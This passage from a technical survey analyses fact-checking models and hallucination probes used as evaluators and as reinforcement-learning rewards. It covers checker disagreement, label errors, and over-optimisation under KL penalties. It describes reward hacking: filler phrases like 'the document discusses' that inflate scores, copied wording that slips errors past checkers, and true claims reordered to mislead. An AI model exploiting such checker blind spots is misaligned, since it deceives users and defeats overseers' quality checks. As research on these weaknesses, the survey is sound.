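Suppose a language model's training data ends in June 2025, and the fictional Kalmar observatory replaces its director, Nils Ek, with Sara Blom in January 2026. In March, the model writes that Nils Ek is the director. It learned this from many documents, so the probe gives the name a low score and does not flag it. If another model correctly names Sara Blom, the probe may flag her name, because nothing in the underlying model's parameters connects her with the job.

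A better probe would not solve this problem, because the hidden states depend only on the model's parameters and input text. Both would be the same if the observatory had kept its old director, so the probe would give the same score. Telling the two cases apart requires new information, which a search-augmented checker can get by finding the announcement.

An error the model makes with high confidence is equally hard to detect. Suppose dozens of websites copied an obituary that wrongly credited Marta Lindqvist with two comets, and the model learned the number from them. Both that claim and the fact that she was Swedish appeared often in its training data, so the model's hidden states are similar when it writes either one, and the probe accepts both. A search could find the encyclopedia entry that credits her with one comet, though it could also find the copied obituary.

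Labels made with web search only partly solve this. Claude might mark "two comets" as wrong in the training data, but a linear probe on the smaller Llama has only about 4,000 weights to cover every subject. It can learn what uncertain recall generally looks like, but it can store few corrections to individual facts. A LoRA probe can store more, but it would still need training examples about those facts.

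*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found evidence of this problem in real models. When a false answer came from an association learned in training, the model's hidden states largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the right answer stored, and found that 9% to 43% of them occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some confident errors recur across different settings, so sampling more answers might not expose them.

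In their last experiment, Obeso and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama answer short factual questions from SimpleQA, a difficult benchmark, and stopped it whenever the probe's score for any token exceeded 0.5. Without the probe, the model got about 21 of every 100 questions right and 55 wrong, and declined to answer the rest. With the probe, it got about ten right and nine wrong. The probe prevented most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones, and about half of the answers that passed were still wrong.

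## What equal benchmark scores do and do not show

Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy and still reject different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) looked for such differences among GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two of the original MiniCheck models. It used the development set of LLM-AggreFact, with RAGTruth divided into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets.

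### Equal scores, different verdicts

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4 on the benchmark and GPT-4-turbo averaged 76.2. With the four parts of RAGTruth counted separately, the averages were 76.7 and 76.9, so which model scores higher depends on how one groups the data.

Godbole and Jia then compared the claims that each checker rejected, dividing the number both rejected by the number at least one rejected. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. If each checker rejects 100 claims, a 50% overlap means they share about 67. A developer who studied only the claims one checker rejected would therefore miss about a third of those the other rejected. The overlap was lowest on datasets with few unsupported claims, presumably because mistaken rejections make up more of each checker's list there.

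The kinds of error also differ between checkers with similar scores, as the table shows for two pairs. The first pair comes from Godbole and Jia. The second comes from Hobbs and Hinson, who tested a commercial decision model and a large general-purpose model on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Test | Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
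| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8 |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | Decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |

On ExpertQA, the two checkers' rates are nearly reversed. The second pair would also behave quite differently in use. Given 800 supported and 200 unsupported claims, the decision model would accept 64 of the unsupported claims, and the general-purpose model would accept 41. But the general-purpose model would wrongly reject 162 supported claims, about twice as many as the decision model would.

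A checker that is strict on one kind of text can be lenient on another. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 91% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT but only 31% of those in AggreFact-CNN, where the claims are whole summaries. Its average score therefore gives little idea of which errors it will make on new material.

Newer models with similar accuracy also make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares jev-1.13.0, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the two models disagreed on 75 claims, of which jev-1.13.0 judged 41 correctly and GPT-6 Astra 34. jev-1.13.0 accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five decision models and also found that, when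 two models have similar balanced accuracy, one can miss many errors while the other raises many false alarms.

The disagreement can be larger outside benchmarks. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used a MiniCheck model and a large language model to check 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which answers questions using Reddit posts. MiniCheck rejected 28.8% of the claims and the large model rejected 11.0%. At least one model rejected 31.1% of the claims, but both rejected only 28% of those, or 8.7% of all claims. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which model was more accurate. But both models found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

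Checkers can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers a related task, judging answers against written criteria. When a decision model was confident but wrong, large language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The labels may be wrong in some of these cases, but a second model would evidently catch few of the first one's confident mistakes.

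### Wrong error rates and rankings

Developers often use a checker to estimate how many of a language model's claims are unsupported. If the true share is e, the share the checker rejects is

rejected share = e × true negative rate + (1 − e) × (1 − true positive rate)

Most claims are usually supported, so a small change in the true positive rate can outweigh a large change in the true negative rate. In TofuEval-MediaSum, about 20% of the claims in each language model's summaries were unsupported. GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, one of the original MiniCheck models, both had a balanced accuracy of about 69% on this dataset. GPT-4-turbo accepted 96% of the supported claims and rejected 41% of the unsupported ones, which implies a rejected share of 11%:

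0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.11

For MiniCheck-RoBERTa, the rates were 75% and 63%, which implies 33%. One checker makes the summaries look about twice as accurate as they are, and the other makes them look much less accurate.

These errors grow when a single unsupported claim counts against a whole summary. People found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of one language model's summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of them and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%.

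The size of the error also varies between the systems tested. In ExpertQA, people judged 22% of the claims from one GPT-4-based system unsupported and 20% of the claims from another. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 75% of the first system's claims and 19% of the second's. Some of that difference may come from ExpertQA's labels, since no checker scores much above 60 on them.

Godbole and Jia also tested whether checkers can rank systems. For each pair of systems, they asked whether the checker and the human labels agreed on which system, if either, had a significantly lower error rate. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on about 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on about 20%. The checkers either missed a real difference or found one the labels did not show, but they never ranked a significantly worse system above a better one. For example, people rejected 9.6% of the claims in news summaries by Llama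 2 13B and 13.5% of those by Mistral 7B, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected about 16% of both. No dataset had more than six systems, so these percentages come from few comparisons.

A new threshold can correct much of the error in estimated rates. Godbole and Jia used labelled claims from one system to set Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold so that it rejected the right share of them, then applied that threshold to five other systems. On the part of RAGTruth that contains answers to search queries, the average error fell from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Tuning a checker for a better benchmark score can make its estimates worse. When Godbole and Jia instead chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the average error rose to 20.2 points.

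### Copied wording

Godbole and Jia found that checkers tend to accept claims that copy the document's wording and to reject those that rephrase it. They measured copying with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Lindqvist found one comet in 1931, and her assistant found another in 1934." The claim "Lindqvist found one comet in 1934" is wrong, but all five of its two-word sequences appear in the document. The correct claim "In 1931, Lindqvist discovered a comet" shares only one of its five sequences ("in 1931") with the document.

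On summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. They also rejected supported claims more often when they shared few words with the document. Part of the reason may be that a copied sentence with one wrong detail is harder to judge than an invented one. GPT-4-turbo showed the same bias, so the small size of the MiniCheck models cannot be the only cause.

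A reward with this bias would favour answers that stay close to the wording of their sources. It would sometimes penalize good writing and make a wrong date or name inside a copied sentence more likely to pass.

### Which answers a checker rewards

Two checkers with equal balanced accuracy can give the higher reward to different answers. Suppose a lenient checker accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones, while a strict checker accepts 70% and rejects 90%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%. An answer earns one point for each accepted claim and loses one for each rejected claim. The model being trained writes a short answer with ten supported claims and a long one with 14 supported and six unsupported claims. On average, the lenient checker gives the long answer the higher score (8.8 versus 8), while the strict checker gives the short answer the higher score (4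 versus 0.8).

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score with perfect verdicts | 10 | 8 |
| Average score from the lenient checker | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Average score from the strict checker | 4.0 | 0.8 |

On average, the lenient checker accepts 14.4 claims in the long answer and rejects 5.6, for a score of 8.8. Training with it would encourage long answers with some unsupported claims, while training with the strict checker would encourage short, correct ones.

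The result depends on how the reward uses the verdicts. If the reward is the share of accepted claims, the lenient checker gives the two answers 0.90 and 0.72 on average, and the strict checker gives them 0.70 and 0.52. The difference is 0.18 in both cases. In general, it equals the true difference in precision, here 0.3, multiplied by

true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

This quantity, known as Youden's index, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it is the same for both checkers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related result for training in which each answer is either right or wrong and the checker errs at random. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is then Youden's index divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

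Experiments have not shown that either kind of error, rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones, is generally worse than the other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs on programming problems with random errors deliberately added to the reward. With 15% of correct programs rejected and 50% of wrong ones accepted, the best average score on the unit tests was 0.886, compared with 0.860 when the two rates were swapped. But with 50% of correct programs rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, the score was 0.896, slightly better than the 0.878 with those rates swapped. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

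Fact-checkers' errors are not random in this way, because they depend on a claim's wording and complexity, which the policy controls. Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy could therefore push a policy towards different kinds of writing, even with a reward based on the share of accepted claims.

### One claim and ten documents

Error rates for a single document can also understate what happens after a search, when any of several documents may support the claim. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 2% of the time on each document, a search returns ten documents, and the errors are independent. The probability that the checker accepts the claim on at least one of them is

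1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

An error rate that seems negligible for one document becomes 18% overall. Keeping the overall rate at 2% would require a rate of about 0.2% per document.

The worst plausible case is that the checker's mistakes on different documents are independent. If its mistakes depended only on the claim, it would make the same mistake on every document, and checking ten documents would be no riskier than checking one. The true risk probably lies between these two cases, because documents returned by the same search resemble each other.

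Godbole and Jia found that dividing a single document into pieces does not have this effect. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B normally reads long documents whole. When Godbole and Jia split documents of more than 500 words into chunks, the model had several chances to accept each claim but accepted claims 6% less often on average. Some claims need evidence from more than one chunk. On WiCE, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63%. Search results are different because each new page adds text that may resemble the claim without supporting it. *ElementCheck* found that a verdict model rejected fewer unsupported sentences when it read more search results.

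### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels in LLM-AggreFact were correct. Seo and colleagues tested that assumption on 1,749 examples from the benchmark's 11 datasets and three others. They had already removed statements that were too vague to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and most statements copied directly from the document.

Four large models judged every example. If a model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4o-mini then checked whether its reasoning was complete, consistent and sound. People examined the 344 examples that remained, spending about four minutes on each. The model was clearly wrong in only 68 of them. The label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole set), and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn that these rates may not hold for the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced their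 sample.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases produced a set called ClearFacts and changed the ranking of the nine models compared. The table gives macro F1 scores for the five models that had scored highest with the original labels, all tested without worked examples. "MiniCheck" is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

| Model | Original labels | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
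| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. Only half a point separates it from fourth place, so its exact rank means little.

The way the labels were corrected somewhat favoured large models. People reviewed only examples where a large model's answer differed from the label, and they did so while reading the model's reasoning. Every correction therefore changed a label to match a large model's answer, and mistakes that the large models shared with the original annotators were missed. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find the errors out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. Another of the four, Llama 3.1 405B, had been MiniCheck's teacher,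 which may have helped MiniCheck.

The 159 ambiguous cases form a separate set called GrayFacts. Measured against the original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 on this set and o1 scored 9.4. This doesn't show that MiniCheck is better at ambiguous claims, because a case could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to score badly.

The share of ambiguous claims that each model accepts is more informative. Seo and colleagues sorted most of the cases into four types:

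- In 38%, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example because it gave only part of a person's name.
- In 30%, the wording had more than one meaning.
- In 20%, the reader needed outside knowledge.
- In 10%, the verdict depended on how exact a number had to be.

For the three most common types, o1 accepted 81% to 87% of the claims when given only an instruction. With nine worked examples in its prompt, it accepted 53% to 60%, close to MiniCheck's 49% to 63%. The examples apparently showed o1 how strict to be. Some of a trained checker's advantage over an untrained large model may likewise come from learning the benchmarks' conventions rather than from reading documents more accurately.

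Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gave such cases their own labels. According to one document, the golfer Jack Nicklaus received his sixth green jacket in 1986. Its summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The document supports this only if the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled needed outside knowledge of this kind.

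Fewer than 1% of the sentences could be read in two ways that led to different verdicts. In one, a plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this sentence if 2007 is when the protests happened, but not if it is when the plant moved.

People also disagree about claims that need no such specialist knowledge. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators checking claims in news reports reached an agreement coefficient of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. One claim was that most states openly describe the structure of the UN Security Council as seriously lacking in legitimacy. Experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most states" requires.

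Some benchmarks also judge whether an answer is true by whether a reference text supports it. According to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), this method often marks correct additional details as hallucinations. Removing such details from the answers reduced the share of factually correct answers labeled as hallucinations from 52.9% to 23.2%. A checker trained to reject whatever the reference omits would score well on these benchmarks, even if it rejected many true statements.

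### Complex claims and worked examples

The nine worked examples raised the scores of 11 of the 12 large models that Seo and colleagues tested. The best, o1, scored 88.7 on ClearFacts, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. GPT-4o improved from 83.3 to 87.3, and it scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of examples, so the choice of examples mattered little. Comparisons that give large models only an instruction, including those in *MiniCheck* and most of those with FaithLens, therefore probably understate what large models can do.

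MiniCheck's shortfall was greatest on claims that need several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. These figures do not fit the overall scores well, and a more detailed breakdown by Seo and colleagues gives slightly different ones:

| Part of ClearFacts | o1 with examples | MiniCheck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from LLM-AggreFact | 90.9 | 86.7 | 4.2 |
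| Hover (multi-hop claims) | 87.9 | 76.8 | 11.1 |
| CoverBench | 78.5 | 60.0 | 18.5 |

About 62% of the examples in ClearFacts come from LLM-AggreFact, so the overall difference of 7.5 points is a poor estimate of the difference on hard claims. A benchmark without Hover and CoverBench would hardly have revealed the weakness on those claims. Seo and colleagues showed with ClearCheck that training on multi-hop data can reduce this weakness.

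### The case for small checkers

Most claims in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents can be checked without long chains of reasoning. On the ClearFacts claims taken from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck scored 86.7, slightly higher than o1 without worked examples (85.4) and about four points lower than o1 with them. For many uses, a loss of four points is acceptable if the checker costs a hundredth as much.

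Studies of commercial decision models suggest the same, although these models may be larger than MiniCheck. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that one such model came within three points of GPT-6 wherever the verdict could be read directly from the text, at 0.36% of the price. It fell behind in mathematics, code and logic, where the verdict has to be worked out. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* reports that such models match or approach a large model on factual errors but lag behind it on logical ones.

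The savings are large enough to determine whether a training run is affordable. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as the decision model. A run with 200,000 answers of 18 claims each would need 3.6 million verdicts, which would cost about $32,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $170 with the decision model.

Ding and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against this defence, because their test consists entirely of summaries. After they removed ambiguous sentences and those that needed outside knowledge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5. MiniCheck caught 26% of the unfaithful sentences and GPT-5 caught 71%.

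The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because Ding and colleagues used it as one of five models to find errors in their labels and because its prompt included the benchmark's definitions. Size alone does not explain the gap, since DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, scored 60.4%, while QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 73.1%. Many of the summaries came from newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and errors in these summaries may be harder to spot than those in MiniCheck's training data. A small gap on LLM-AggreFact, much of which dates from 2023 or earlier, may therefore not hold for current models' output.

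A less expensive verdict does not help when the search has failed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared large models' accuracy when they judged claims using documents found by a simple word-matching search and then using evidence people had selected. The selected evidence raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, several times the difference between o1 and MiniCheck on ordinary claims.

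## What happens to a checker's errors when outputs are selected to pass it

A checker's benchmark score is an average over text that wasn't selected to pass the checker. Suppose a checker classifies 99.99% of a model's outputs correctly. Its errors hardly matter while they stay that rare. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the checker scores highly by mistake, so a low error rate at the start of training is weak evidence of a low rate at the end.

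### How training reweights outputs

How common an output becomes depends on its reward and on how far training lets the policy move from its starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

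Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces output y, π(y) for the policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now define a target distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

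β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The policy cannot change β ln Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the best possible policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any output's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(1/β) under the formula. When β is 1, that factor is about 2.7, so a checker that rarely errs on ordinary text will also rarely err on the trained policy's text. When β is 0.05, the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to guarantee a low error rate.

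### A pattern found once in 100,000 outputs

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a pattern of text that the starting model produces once in 100,000 outputs. Outputs with the pattern get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.5.

With β at 0.05, training multiplies the pattern's odds by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1 in 100,000 to 0.22 to 1, so the pattern makes up 0.22/1.22, or 18%, of the outputs. Small changes in β make a large difference:

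| β | Share of outputs with the pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 18% |
| 0.04 | 73% |
| 0.03 | 99.4% |

The change is abrupt because it depends on whether a fixed gain in reward exceeds the penalty for divergence. If the policy produced only the pattern, its reward would rise by 0.5 and its divergence would be ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The penalty is β times the divergence, so at a β of 0.05 it is 0.58, which is more than the gain, and at 0.03 it is only 0.35. Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the pattern's rarity, greater rarity gives little protection. A pattern found once in a million outputs would still make up 95% of outputs at a β of 0.03.

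An ordinary test would very likely miss the problem. A test of 13,000 outputs from the starting model, about as many items as the original LLM-AggreFact, would contain 0.13 examples of the pattern on average, and 88% of such tests would contain none. Even a perfect score on all 13,000 would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the checker's error rate was below about 1 in 4,300. A 95% chance of finding at least one example would require about 300,000 outputs. After training at a β of 0.05, a sample of 100 outputs from the policy would contain about 18 examples.

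Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. Its accuracy on other text can therefore be misleading.

### When selection does no harm

The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the starting model sometimes produces the pattern, and that no other output earns more than 0.5. Real training often breaks at least one of these assumptions.

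A policy can only learn from outputs it writes. If the policy didn't change during a run of 200,000 answers, a pattern with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about twice. A pattern with a probability of 1 in 10 million would probably never appear, so its reward would have no effect.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a stronger result for a simplified policy with a single prompt. They compare training on the correct reward with training on a faulty one that differs only on outputs the policy is unlikely to produce at the start. Over a fixed training time, the two policies stay almost identical, even if every possible output contributes to each update. However, the initial probability of those outputs must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training time increases.

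In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an output is proportional to its current probability, so a pattern a thousand times rarer takes roughly a thousand times as long to spread. Rarity therefore delays the harm much more than it reduces the final amount. Real language models may learn such patterns faster than this model implies, because rewarding a stock phrase in one answer also makes it more likely in answers to other prompts.

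Selection is also harmless if truthful answers get as much reward as the pattern and are easier to learn. Suppose 20% of the starting model's outputs are truthful answers that also get a reward of 1. The pattern's share rises from 0.001% to only about 0.005%, however small β is, because the truthful answers take nearly all the probability.

This protection weakens if the checker wrongly rejects some true claims. If the truthful answers score 0.9, the pattern's share is still only 0.04% at a β of 0.05, but it reaches 52% at a β of 0.01. False rejections make false accepts more dangerous because a faulty answer can then score higher than any truthful one.

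Accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward works, and some errors even help. Shang and colleagues show that training can stall on mediocre outputs that are common at the start, and that a reward that underrates these outputs can lead to a better policy sooner. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks every output correctly can still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to write.

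### Early studies of over-optimisation

Researchers first measured this problem in reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. When Gao and colleagues trained a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The large model's score R followed the curve

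R = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. More training data for the smaller models led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

Independent, normally distributed errors alone would not have produced the fall in the true score. Suppose the smaller reward model's score is the true score plus such errors, and the true score is also normally distributed, with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any increase in the measured score is real, and the true score does not decline as the measured one rises. A decline means that the errors are distributed differently, or that training has found outputs on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

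In these experiments, penalising divergence worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. In the worked case, for example, raising the pattern to 18% of outputs takes a divergence of only about 1.6. By their formula, picking the best of 13 answers moves a model about equally far, but it would find the pattern only about 0.013% of the time.

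*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their result concerns reward models trained on comparisons, but if something similar holds for fact-checkers, enlarging the training set would be a slow way to make them safe to optimise against.

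*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if extremely large errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward, despite the divergence penalty, while being no more useful than the starting model. Errors that large cannot occur when the reward is the share of accepted claims, which cannot exceed 1, but smaller ones can, such as the error of 0.5 in the worked case.

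### Empty sentences that raise the score

Small fact-checkers do have patterns of the kind the worked case describes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic checkers of summaries. Five, including MiniCheck and AlignScore, were older methods or models trained for the task. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model prompted to score how consistent a summary was with its source.

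They first tested how much the checkers' success depended on surface features. They trained a simple classifier to predict the human labels from features such as shared words, shared names and the summary's length relative to the source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checkers did worse on the hard summaries, although MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini held up better than most.

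Next, they measured whether scores responded to the right changes. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version in which a person had corrected only the errors. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the faulty summaries in ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing them, reordering their sentences, or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source document. For most of the checkers, including MiniCheck, adding the irrelevant sentence often raised the score at least as much as correcting the errors did. The added sentence was an accurate filler claim that left the original error in place.

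MiniCheck was also sensitive to negation that didn't change a sentence's meaning. Its score often fell when a sentence saying that someone mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day was reworded to say that they did not realise it was not on that day.

To test whether anyone could deliberately exploit such weaknesses, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each checker's highest-scoring summaries. From these they built the fragment "the document discusses", which contains no information about any document. They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary follows from the document. They scored each one both alone and as an addition to real summaries.

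Four of the checkers, including MiniCheck, scored the phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The human corrections had raised scores by about as much, and replacing a summary by an older or smaller model with one by GPT-4 or Gemini often raised them by less.

Ramprasad and Wallace chose some striking examples to illustrate the effect:

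| Checker | Claim | Original score | With the added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | The UK release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

With a threshold of 0.5, MiniCheck would still have rejected the claim about water, so a reward based on its verdicts would not have changed. A reward based directly on its scores would have risen by almost 0.5.

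The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, but it was less reliable when an article contradicted what was generally true. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it facts from Wikipedia and false versions of them, along with articles rewritten to support the false versions. It scored an unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the article was accurate and in 3.1% when the article had been rewritten. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed with the rewritten articles. It apparently relied partly on what it had learned in training, which is a problem if a document is fictional or reports a recent change.

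One could object that nobody designed these checkers for sentences such as "the document discusses". Such sentences are out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), so mistakes on them are weak evidence about normal use. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present their checkers as suitable for any document and any summary, so it is unclear what the intended distribution would be.

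The objection is reasonable if the checker is only used to evaluate text from models that were not trained against it. It is much weaker when the checker's score is used as a reward, because training then favours outputs that score highly, whether or not they resemble the checker's training data.

A stronger reason for caution is that these tests had no separate step for extracting claims. An extractor such as VeriScore's might discard an empty sentence before it reached the verdict model. If it didn't, the sentence could raise the score by counting as an extra accepted claim. For example, if an answer had eight of ten claims accepted, two accepted empty sentences would raise its precision from 80% to 83%. Extraction also does not correct biases that affect the claims themselves, such as the tendency to accept wording copied from the document.

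Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* that persuasive rewording also lowers checkers' accuracy, even when they have the correct evidence.

### True statements arranged to mislead

A text can also mislead even when every claim in it is supported. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that readers infer more than a text states. Splitting a text into claims may therefore lose what the text implies.

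*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. In its opening example, a man named Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

The benchmark contains 1,303 television transcripts and literary works, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program changed their order. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the previous one. The four difficulty levels differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, and the hardest level reverses three to six of them. People who checked 200 of the misleading summaries found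 that at least 96% at each level had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well various checkers separated accurate summaries from misleading ones. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Checker | What it judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5 |
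| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | The whole summary | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and the order of events | 65.3 |

FACTSCORE did no better than guessing, although the same model had some success when it read the whole summary. DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' method, checks each fact, puts the confirmed events in the source's order, and lowers the score if the summary's order differs. It was only one point better than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. The comparison did not include MiniCheck or the strongest models of the time, and newer models may do much better.

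The benchmark shows that the checker misses some misleading text, but this alone does not make a policy more likely to produce it. If the accurate and misleading versions earn the same reward, the selection formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The policy would shift toward the misleading version only if that version earned a higher reward or were easier to write.

VeriScore often rejects claims that link two facts, so a policy could earn a higher reward by stating two facts next to each other without saying that one caused the other. Readers would probably still infer the connection, but the checker would have no causal claim to reject.

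### A controlled test from mathematics

Patterns that fool a checker affect training only if the policy produces them. The closest controlled experiment comes from mathematics, where a verifier compares a model's final answer with a known correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether verifiers that do better on a fixed test also work better as rewards.

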